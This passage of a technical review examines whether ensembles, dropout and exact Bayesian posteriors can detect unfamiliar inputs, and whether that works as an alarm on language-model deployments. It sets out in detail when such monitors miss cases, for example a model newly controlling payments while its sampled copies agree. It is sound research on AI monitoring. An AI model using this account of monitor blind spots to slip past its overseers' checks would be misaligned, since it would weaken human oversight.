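The two-point example confirms this. With σ² and λ both equal to 1 and a prior mean of zero, the solution is θ = (ỹ₁ + ỹ₂ + θ̃)/3. The three terms in the numerator are independent and each has variance 1, so the variance of θ is 3/9, or 1/3, which matches the exact posterior variance of 1/(1 + 1 + 1). The noise added to the targets contributes two-thirds of the variance of θ, and the prior draw contributes the rest. The prediction's variance is x²/3, which is 3 at x = 3.

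For an input unlike the training data, the shares can be very different. In the case of the 100 examples at (1, 1), noise added to the targets changes only the sum of a member's two weights. If ordinary weight decay pulled every member toward zero, each would end up with two equal weights, and all of them would predict exactly 0 at (1, −1), even though that input resembles nothing in the training set. If each member is instead pulled toward its own prior draw, it keeps the difference between weights that it had in that draw. The variance at (1, −1) is then 2, which is the exact answer, and all of it comes from the prior draws.

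Random starting weights can have the same effect by accident. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes both weights equally on these examples because the two input values are equal. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its random starting value unless weight decay removes it. In the 2016 paper, Osband and colleagues relied on random starting weights "as a prior to induce diversity". They were surprised that this was enough to keep large networks varied in situations absent from their training data, and warned that it would not work everywhere.

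It can fail when every training target is zero. Every resample then contains only zeros as well, a network that outputs zero for all inputs fits it perfectly, and all the members may settle on that answer. Osband and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. All the targets were zero except the one at the right-hand end. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, in three ways:

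- Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the points exactly and agreed almost everywhere, including far outside the data.
- Bootstrapped networks disagreed widely to the right, since about 35% of resamples of eleven points leave out the single non-zero one. To the left, where every nearby target was zero, they agreed almost completely however far the input lay from the data.
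- Bootstrapped networks with an added prior mechanism did not show this false agreement on the left.

A company could run into the same problem if it trained several networks to predict whether a request will lead to harm, using logs that contain no harmful incidents. Each resample of the logs would also contain none, so the networks could all predict "no harm" for a kind of request that never appeared in the logs.

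### Randomized prior functions

The prior mechanism that Osband and colleagues proposed adds a fixed random function to every member of the ensemble. For each member k, the procedure is:

1. Create a trainable network f_k with random starting weights.
2. Make a noisy or resampled copy of the training data, D_k.
3. Create a second random network, p_k, and freeze its weights.
4. Train f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits D_k.
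5. Use f_k + p_k as the member's prediction.

Near the training data, f_k learns to cancel the random function p_k, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, training has not pushed f_k to cancel p_k, so the predictions differ because each member has a different p_k. For example, if all the targets are zero, f_k has to learn the negative of p_k at the training inputs, but it is unlikely to cancel p_k perfectly everywhere else.

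For linear models, this method also yields exact posterior samples. There is no such proof for deep networks, but Osband and colleagues found that it worked much better than pulling the weights toward a random draw. They suggest this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so it is easier to impose a prior belief on the outputs directly. Starting weights also have to suit the training procedure, and using a separate frozen network as the prior means they can be chosen for that purpose alone. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the version that acts on the weights "anchored ensembling" and credits a 2020 paper by Pearce and colleagues with showing that it approximates posterior inference.

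The main experiments were in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and must decide which untried actions to explore. In one task, the program moves down a grid for N steps, going left or right at each step. Every move to the right incurs a small penalty, and only a path that goes right every time earns a reward. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N attempts to learn this path. Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on grids up to N = 60. Ensembles with prior functions learned the path in a number of attempts that grew roughly as N³. Ensembles that relied only on resampling, or on a pull toward each member's starting weights, failed on the large grids, as did dropout after tuning. In a second task, swinging a pole upright on a cart, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

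These tasks need ensemble members that disagree about untried situations, which is much of what a detector needs. But the tasks involve no threshold or count of false alarms, so they don't measure detection accuracy. The method also requires someone to choose the size of the random functions. When it was too small, the ensembles settled too early on a poor strategy, and when it was too large, they needed more data to overcome it. Osband and colleagues left open which kinds of prior function suit a given problem. Choosing one for a language model would be hard, because the function would have to produce varied but sensible predictions over tens of thousands of possible tokens.

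### Why practice moved to deep ensembles

Resampling leaves each network with only about 63% of the distinct training examples, because the chance that a given example never appears in a resample of size N is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, for large N. This loss is usually acceptable for simple models that always reach the same solution on the same data, since they have no other source of variety. Neural networks, however, can reach different solutions from different starting weights even when the data are identical.

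Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every network on the full dataset, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples. This gave good results in their experiments, while resampling the data made performance worse. Deep ensembles of this kind became the standard method, and the five networks they recommended as a default is still a common size. The compute needed for training and the storage both grow in proportion to the number of networks.

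In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) had already compared the options on image classification. They built ensembles of four or five networks and averaged the members' predictions. The table gives the percentage of test images each ensemble classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | One network | Different starts, full data | Resampled data, same start | Both |
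|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles of networks trained on the full data from different starting weights gave the best result in every row, and in the last row the resampled ensemble did worse than a single network trained on all the data. To test whether missing or duplicated images caused the drop, Lee and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 ensemble on 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the full set, with no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the missing images.

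In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether resampling would help if the networks did not lose so much data. After they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler baselines. They concluded that the role of randomized data as a source of uncertainty in deep learning was in doubt. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, also found that resampling reduced performance. Their datasets included film reviews as well as images, so the problem is not confined to vision.

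Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues tested on 49 Atari video games in 2016, ended up not using the bootstrap. They let each of its ten heads learn from a given game with probability p. Performance was similar whatever the value of p, so they set it to 1 to save computation, which meant that every head learned from all the data. They called the result "strange" and suggested the heads' different starting weights, among other things, as a possible explanation.

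Most of this evidence concerns accuracy or game scores. An ensemble could lose some accuracy and still give better warnings, so these results do not show which kind of ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs better. They still matter for a frontier model, because its developer is unlikely to accept weaker members in exchange for better warnings.

### What deep ensembles leave out

Networks trained on identical data can share errors that come from the noise in those data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of an ensemble's average prediction as

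σ²_data + σ²_training / M,

where the first term comes from chance variation in the training targets and the second from the randomness of training. Adding members reduces only the second term. The disagreement among the members estimates σ²_training but gives no estimate of σ²_data, since all of them learned from the same targets.

Their remedy is a gentler form of the bootstrap that discards no data. They train five networks as usual and save a copy of each 70% of the way through. Each finished network predicts an average and a noise level for every training input, and they simulate new targets from these predictions. They then return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated targets. Starting late keeps the retrained network close to its original solution, so the change in its predictions mostly reflects the new targets. This adds about 30% to the computation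 needed for training and doubles the number of networks to run on each new input.

To have known answers to test against, they fitted another kind of model to each of eight standard regression datasets and treated its predictions as the true values. They simulated 100 training sets from each model and checked how often an 80% confidence interval contained the true value at each test input. Their score is the average squared difference between that frequency and 80%, so lower is better. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, their method scored 0.026, an ordinary deep ensemble 0.082 and a plain bootstrap 0.33. Their method beat the deep ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. The plain bootstrap did worse than the deep ensemble on all eight, and its prediction errors were often around 20% larger. So chance variation in the data mattered, but plain resampling measured it poorly.

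How much varying the training data matters depends on the amount of data. In a separate simulation based on measurements of proteins, Sluijterman and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on the same targets with 50 trained on different simulated targets. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the targets accounted for most of the variance, and their effect was still significant for larger training sets. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* examines deep classification tasks. It trained a deep ensemble on each of several resamples and split the bootstrap's mutual information into a part due to resampling and a part due to random seeds. The seeds accounted for most of it, and a deep ensemble trained on the full data captured that part. The two results are compatible, since one concerns small, noisy regression problems and the other classification. It is not obvious which applies to language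 models, because their training sets are enormous but may contain only a few examples on a particular subject.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) makes a theoretical case for combining prior functions with bootstrapping. In a linear model, an ensemble that uses both can match the exact posterior with well-chosen parameters. Without bootstrapping, the paper derives a minimum expected distance from the posterior that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio along different directions of the input. In the two-point example, if each member fits the original targets and varies only in its prior draw, the variance of the slope is 1/9, a third of the correct value. With 99 examples at x = 1, it would be 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.01.

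However, this correction is mostly useful near the training data. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using their intervals to detect OOD inputs because the intervals "simply cannot be trusted in regions with little training data". They assume, among other things, that the ensemble's average prediction has no systematic error, and they see no reason to expect that to hold far from the training data. They would rather combine the method with a separate OOD detector.

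### Separate solutions or variations on one

If random starting weights cause most of the disagreement, the networks must extrapolate differently even though they fit the same data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined this in *Deep Ensembles*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks with different starting weights reached similar accuracy, but their final weight vectors were almost perpendicular, and they gave different answers on many images. Snapshots from one training run were much more alike. Both the starting weights and the order of the training examples made the networks differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect.

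They then made variants of a single trained network by several methods, including dropout with a randomly chosen keep probability. A variant can disagree with the original merely because it is less accurate, so they compared disagreement at a given level of accuracy. Even variants with very different weights from the original made similar predictions. Separately trained networks had a much better trade-off between disagreement and accuracy than dropout or any of the other methods, and the difference was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

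Earlier work had found curved paths of low training loss that connect the solutions, so the common picture of them as separate valleys in a landscape, with height representing loss, is only partly right. Fort and colleagues showed that the predictions change along such a path even though accuracy hardly does. For an ensemble, it matters that many different functions fit the training data about equally well and that random starts find several of them.

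Networks trained from separate starts also disagreed more on unfamiliar images than snapshots from one run did. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is proportional to the mutual information. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, the divergence was 0.384 for separate starts and 0.153 for snapshots. For random variants of a single solution, it ranged from 0.034 to 0.155, depending on the method. The comparison did not include dropout and covered only the unfamiliar images, but a detector works only if the same members disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

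In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Osband and colleagues compared the bootstrap with dropout on 20 noisy points from a wavy curve, with inputs between 0 and 0.6 and between 0.8 and 1, leaving a gap in the middle. An ensemble of 50 bootstrapped networks gave what they considered reasonable uncertainty. With dropout, the average prediction in the gap went far outside the range of the data, the individual passes were implausibly jagged, and the passes barely varied near the training points, even though these were noisy. They suspected that dropout only makes local changes to one fitted network, which agrees with what Fort and colleagues later found.

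Osband and colleagues also criticized how dropout handles training points with similar inputs but very different targets. A dropout network trained on squared error learns the average of the targets, and its passes stay close to that average. Bootstrapped networks vary more because they learn from different subsets of the points. Osband and colleagues concede that dropout may not be the cause, because any posterior that assumes the same noise level everywhere could behave the same way. They judged both this example and their first by eye, on small problems.

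More disagreement does not necessarily make an ensemble better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that differences among members, however measured, did not meaningfully improve an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data. The differences correlated strongly with how much a single larger network improved on a smaller one, and a larger network could match the ensemble's benefits. This is consistent with the finding that separate starts reach different solutions, but it weakens the case that those differences explain why ensembles cope better with shifted data. An operator of a frontier model may have no larger network to switch to, but could still use the disagreement as a sign that a better model would answer differently.

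## Would exact Bayesian uncertainty flag an unfamiliar context?

Even an exact Bayesian posterior can have no uncertainty about inputs unlike anything in the training data, although computing it exactly might remove some failures of dropout and ensembles, which only approximate it. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, show how an exact posterior can lack this uncertainty with a thought experiment. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, which give different answers for every input. Enough data from one small region will identify the true function, and the posterior then has no uncertainty anywhere, including regions with no data.

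Whether a neural network's posterior is uncertain away from the data depends on which functions the prior favors. Researchers have often assumed that the variety of functions a network can represent keeps the posterior uncertain there, but Henning and colleagues doubt this.

### The prior decides what happens away from the data

A Gaussian process makes the role of the prior explicit through its kernel, k(x, x′), which is the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is σ² and there is one training input x₁, then the posterior variance at x is

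1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ²).

The table gives this variance for three priors, with σ² = 0.02 and d as the distance from the training input.

| Prior belief about the function | Kernel | Variance at d = 0 | At d = 1 | At d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It varies smoothly | exp(−d²/2) | 0.02 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| It is constant | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| It repeats every 3 units | exp(−2 sin²(πd/3)) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

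The single observation is equally probable under all three priors, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Yet at a distance of 3, exact Bayesian inference leaves the uncertainty as high as before training under one prior and close to zero under the other two.

Uncertainty measures distance from the data only under the smooth prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why this also holds with many training points. Under that prior, the posterior variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training inputs, and this sum resembles a standard estimate of how densely the inputs are packed.

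For an infinitely wide Bayesian network, the architecture determines the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of a ReLU network lacks the properties that make the smooth kernel useful, because its prior variance changes with the size of the input and its covariance has no clear relation to distance. When they applied exact inference to such a network with 20 training points from two clusters in a plane, the uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when the researchers sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that comes close to the exact posterior. With 50 training points in two concentric rings, the ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty center or between the rings, while a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel did.

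This is compatible with Foong and colleagues' earlier comparison, because an exact posterior can be much better than dropout and still be a poor indicator of where the data lie.

The choice of prior causes the same problem for the randomized prior functions described earlier. In a one-dimensional test, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that random ReLU networks were almost straight lines over the range of interest. Fitting a nearly straight function at the training points also determines its values in the gaps between them, so the model had little uncertainty there even though its predictions were wrong. A prior whose functions vary over shorter distances preserved the uncertainty in the gaps.

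A short length-scale is harder to use when inputs have many dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, then tested whether uncertainty could separate those digits from the other eight and from pictures of clothing. The smooth kernel had an AUROC of 0.892 on the other digits and 0.979 on clothing, compared with 0.884 and 0.995 for a one-layer ReLU kernel. Both did well, but the smooth kernel no longer had a clear advantage. Some unfamiliar images were closer, pixel by pixel, to the training images than some new images of the familiar digits were. For a language model, someone would have to choose a measure of distance between deployment contexts, which is at least as hard as choosing one for images.

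### A rare input can have a certain answer

The posterior measures uncertainty about an answer, which differs from how unusual the input is. Osband and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a program that learns a reward equal to a weighted sum of its inputs, plus noise. A bonus for inputs that have been rare so far can make such a program explore. They show that this bonus does not match the uncertainty about the reward, even when the program estimates the density of inputs perfectly.

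In the earlier linear example, with 100 training examples at (1, 1), an input closer to the data can have a higher exact variance. The input (2, 2) is 1.41 units from the data, and the variance of its prediction is 0.04. The input (1.5, 0.5) is half as far away, but its variance is 0.51, about 13 times higher. The prediction at (2, 2) depends only on the sum of the two weights, which the data determine closely, while the prediction at (1.5, 0.5) also depends on their difference, which the data don't constrain. A detector based on distance would therefore rank (2, 2) as the riskier input, even though the expected error is larger at (1.5, 0.5).

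The gap widens with the number of input variables, d. The number of measurements needed to cover the input space to within a distance ε grows as (1/ε)^d, whereas the number needed to determine a linear model's d weights can be roughly proportional to d. After that many measurements, nearly every input the model receives will be new, but it can still predict the output for most of them confidently.

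Good generalization requires confidence on inputs unlike the training data, which conflicts with using uncertainty to detect novelty. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave. A prior that favored periodic functions gave a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the smooth prior. But it also kept the model confident far outside the range of the data, so uncertainty no longer flagged those inputs as unfamiliar. Similarly, a language model that has learned addition should be certain about sums that nobody has written down before.

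*Exactness at Inference* (2026) concludes that what the training data settle depends on the hypothesis class, so the decision to abstain does too. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that a poor score on an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark may therefore reflect a mismatch between the benchmark and the quantity being estimated, rather than a bad estimate of uncertainty.

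*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole approach of using label uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks learns whatever features separate the two. If a dog happens to have the truck-like features, the classifier will confidently label it a truck, because its training never required it to learn what dogs look like.

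In experiments by Li and colleagues, uncertainty scores flagged familiar inputs and missed unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Networks are uncertain about these photographs even when trained on similar ones, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test on text, the researchers used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI.

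The scores came from single networks, which weakens these results as evidence against disagreement between networks. Henning and colleagues recommend disagreement because plausible networks can all agree that an image is ambiguous. SNLI also uses the same three-way question as the training data, so BART may have been confident and right. Missing the novelty would then have harmed nobody, though it would still be a detection failure.

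### Features that never varied in training

Exact inference can also leave a lot of uncertainty about details irrelevant to the answer. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black. The network receives them as zeros, so the weights attached to them cannot affect any prediction during training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the posterior for such a weight is the same as its prior, provided the prior treats it as independent of the others. If a later image has bright corners, the Bayesian network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior and passes the result to its next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero, so a network trained that way ignores the corners.

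The proof extends to any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two inputs that are always equal. The effect on accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a network sampled by HMC classified 44% correctly and an ordinarily trained one 69%, although the HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate on normal photographs. On foggy MNIST digits, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

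However, inaccurate networks can still warn an operator that an input is unfamiliar. Random weights should make the sampled networks disagree about an image with bright corners, and the operator could use that disagreement as an alarm, whereas ordinary networks that all ignore the corners would agree. Consistent with this, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that HMC networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers and unfamiliar objects better than deep ensembles did, even though they were less accurate on corrupted photographs. So exact inference can improve detection, at least on standard image benchmarks.

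Training data cannot show whether a feature that never varied is important. Suppose every tested prompt for an assistant had the same date format and the same line stating that a person would review the reply. Changing the date format and removing that line would both alter features that had been constant, and the posterior would contain no evidence that one change is more serious than the other. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which gives little variance to weights in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It made the Bayesian networks much more accurate on shifted images, but it works by reducing the random variation that might have triggered an alarm.

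### What more familiar data does to the warning

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes a worse detector as a developer collects more familiar data. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on one set of weights, so models drawn from it no longer disagree, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this by training a final layer on features from an existing network to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks, with an approximate posterior over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network without a posterior. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 training images or fewer, as this argument would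 predict.

Young's hidden-bit example showed that the collapse is not inevitable. Young also proves that familiar data can slightly increase the uncertainty in some problems of this kind. In a Gaussian process example, the mutual information at an unseen input rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as familiar examples increased from 2 to 32. Disagreement disappears only when familiar data determine every parameter that affects the new input. Li and colleagues tested a small layer on fixed features, where the data could determine all of these parameters.

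The problem is even harder for large language models, which have enormous training sets, because an ensemble can lose the warning even when the exact posterior keeps it. Young tested this with a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, in which the label at place 1 matches the bit 90% of the time. An exact posterior gives equal weight to a 90/10 prediction and a 10/90 prediction, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats, the unit Young uses. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict the label from many simulated versions of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every member had learned the best single prediction, 50/50. The entropy of that prediction is high, but an alarm based on disagreement would not trigger.

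### Is novelty what an operator needs to know about?

Uncertainty about the answer may still be a more useful signal than unfamiliarity. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch a network's errors, and that researchers adopted out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only as a proxy for this. OOD detection gives the wrong result when a network handles an unfamiliar input correctly or makes a mistake on a familiar one.

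Guérin and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. After they doubled the brightness, it still got 80.4% right. A perfect detector of brightened photographs would flag all of them, and about four in five of those flags would be needless. It would also pass every ordinary photograph, including the 6.3% that the network got wrong. They compared six monitors on 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets with two kinds of network, and concluded that good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety and that the monitor with the best scores is not necessarily the best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) later adopted the same standard for its own tests of monitors.

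Bayesian uncertainty suits this goal better. If the prior is right, the exact predictive probabilities are correct on average, even for unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over the functions that the prior allows, answers given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. However, familiar data can test the prior's assumptions about the function only where those data lie. Measuring errors also requires known correct answers, which image datasets include but operators rarely have for contexts that customers have just invented.

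### Four cases for a language model

The table applies this to an alarm meant to detect when a language model is in an unfamiliar deployment context. The table assumes the operator can draw several models from an exact posterior and compare their predictions.

| Context | Sampled models | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Agree | A tested reference tool for pharmacists receives a question about the usual dose of a common antibiotic | No flag, correctly |
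| Familiar | Disagree | The same tool receives a hard but routine question about two drugs that doctors rarely combine | Needless flag |
| Unfamiliar | Agree | A model tested on drafting emails to suppliers now controls the payment system, and a supplier writes: "Please pay this invoice to our new account by Friday" | Miss |
| Unfamiliar | Disagree | A factory connects a model to a machine whose command language appears nowhere in its training data | Correct flag |

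The flag on the rare drug combination is unnecessary only because the alarm is meant to find new contexts. This context isn't new, since the developer tested the tool on hard questions and knows that pharmacists check the answers. An operator who wants to catch errors would find the flag useful, because the sampled models disagree about a medical fact and at least some of them must be wrong. But if such questions are common, they could crowd out the few flags from new contexts in the review queue.

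In the payment case, every word of the supplier's email is ordinary. When the model only drafted emails, an accountant read its reply before any money moved, but now the model's output makes the payment directly. The sampled models may all predict that the next step is to enter the new account number and send the money. If half of them give that step a probability of 99% and the other half 97%, the mutual information is only about 0.004 bits. A threshold low enough to catch the payment would probably also flag a large share of ordinary requests.

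Judging the alarm by errors reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the invoice is genuine, nobody needed to review the payment. If a fraudster sent the email, all the sampled models have made the same mistake, so comparing them cannot reveal it. A better approximation to the posterior would not help, because certainty about what the email asks for is justified, and the danger comes from how the models' output is now used.

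The company could instead train a model to predict whether a payment will turn out to be fraudulent, and measure the uncertainty of that prediction. This is closer to what the operator wants to know. But the company has no records yet of payments that the language model made on its own, so the uncertainty about them would depend heavily on the prior.

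## How well did the two methods detect unfamiliar inputs in smaller models?

An exact posterior is infeasible to compute, so the practical case for either method depends on how dropout and ensembles have performed in tests. These tests used deep ensembles, so the results are only indirect evidence about bootstrapping.

### Distorted photographs

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, a single ordinary network, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence using one number fitted on familiar data. They also tested variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and methods that use less computation by randomizing only the last layer.

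The main image tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the test photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, for a total of 80 distortions. The correct labels stayed the same, so it was possible to check whether the predicted probabilities were still trustworthy. The table gives medians across the distorted test sets. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower values are better for both.

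| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Every method's uncertainty became less reliable as the distortion increased. The ensemble did best in three of the four columns and was close behind dropout in the other. Its advantage was larger on the harder distortions. On the worst quarter of distorted CIFAR-10 sets for each method, calibration error was at least 0.174 for dropout and at least 0.110 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse Brier score, which suggests that its probabilities were less informative about individual photographs.

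Temperature scaling worked well on familiar photographs and mild distortions but fell behind other methods as the shift increased. An operator who finds that a model's confidence is accurate on tested uses therefore can't assume it will be accurate elsewhere. Ensembles with five members gave most of the benefit, and adding members, up to 50, helped a little more.

Randomizing only the last layer would save computation in a big model, because the rest of the network would run only once per input. But last-layer dropout barely improved on the single network's median Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.416 against 0.425), and its predictions were less uncertain than full dropout's on shifted and unfamiliar data.

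Ovadia and colleagues also showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most methods still gave confident answers, although no digit label could be right. Variational inference did best, but they found it hard to get working on ImageNet or on text, and they warn that the ranking on digits does not carry over to other datasets.

Overconfident networks can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. If a network usually gives digits 99.9% confidence and letters 97%, it is badly wrong about the letters, but a threshold of 98% separates the two. In 2022 Yang and colleagues measured this separation on digits with the same type of network. Against a near-OOD group of the letters and some pictures of clothing, a single network's highest class probability and Monte Carlo dropout both had an AUROC of 0.915, while a deep ensemble had 0.961. These results are consistent with the earlier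 finding of overconfidence, but they show that an operator can get a usable signal from such networks by setting the threshold from scores on familiar inputs.

### Newsgroups, advertisements and bacteria

The text experiment in the 2019 comparison is closer to language models, though the network was tiny by current standards. Ovadia and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order, to sort posts from ten internet discussion groups by topic. It classified 95.5% of the test posts correctly. They then gave it posts from ten other groups, which resemble near-OOD inputs, and passages from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a text collection further from the training data.

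Most methods gave the highest entropy to the separate collection, less to the other groups and the least to familiar posts, which is the order an operator would want. But only the ensemble gave consistently higher entropy to posts from the other groups. Dropout separated both kinds of unfamiliar text from familiar posts more clearly than the single network did. Dropout used only five random passes, while the ensemble had ten members, but the image tests showed little gain beyond about five passes, so the smaller number probably doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

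The study also tested answering only when the system's confidence passed a threshold, which is close to a rule for sending the remaining cases to a person. With familiar and unfamiliar texts mixed together, the ensemble had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. The last-layer methods did worse than the single network, especially on the separate collection, where they made more high-confidence errors.

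The advertising data consisted of 37 million examples from a contest to predict whether people would click on an ad. Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Ensembles gave the best predictions at most levels of replacement. Dropout had the better Brier score when the probability was above 60%, one of the few cases in the study where it beat the ensemble under heavy shift.

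In their last test, the researchers trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes the networks had never seen. The ensemble again did best and dropout came second. Even so, fewer than 65% of the predictions the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were correct. If a laboratory skipped human review for those predictions, more than a third of them would be wrong. The exact share depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences in the mixture, which the researchers chose.

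All these results use the confidence or entropy of the averaged prediction. That entropy is the sum of the members' disagreement and their average entropy, by the formula for mutual information. A good result for the ensemble therefore does not show that disagreement caused it.

### Detection scores on standard benchmarks

Ovadia and colleagues plotted entropy on unfamiliar inputs as histograms, which do not give a single detection score. Yang and colleagues reported AUROC scores in OpenOOD, where they ran 35 methods in one code base and used the same type of network for every method on a given dataset. The table compares the two methods with three ways of using a single network. The plain baseline scores each input by its highest class probability. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training images.

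| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.776 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.799 | 0.822 |

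The deep ensemble beat the plain baseline by about 0.03 to 0.04 in all four columns, while Monte Carlo dropout improved on it by 0 to 0.018. Temperature scaling, which needs only one network and one pass, beat dropout in every column. The nearest-neighbour detector nearly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and beat it on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

The division into near and far also did not predict difficulty for CIFAR-100. The baseline, dropout and the ensemble all scored lower on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD images, although far-OOD images are supposed to be easier to detect.

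Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, but the updated benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Over three training runs, the baseline's AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.0025 for near-OOD images and 0.0043 for far-OOD images. Dropout's near-OOD gain of 0.004 could easily be chance, but the ensemble's gain of 0.037 is much too large to be chance.

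The update tests about 40 methods, but Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are not among them, so the 2022 figures have no direct replacement. Other detectors have improved. On CIFAR-10, a network also trained to recognize how far an image had been rotated scored 0.927 on near-OOD images, and one trained with a modified loss scored 0.923 on near-OOD images and 0.967 on far-OOD images. No method was best on every dataset. On the full ImageNet, the highest near-OOD score was 0.822, from a single network that combined varied training images with a method for adjusting its internal activity.

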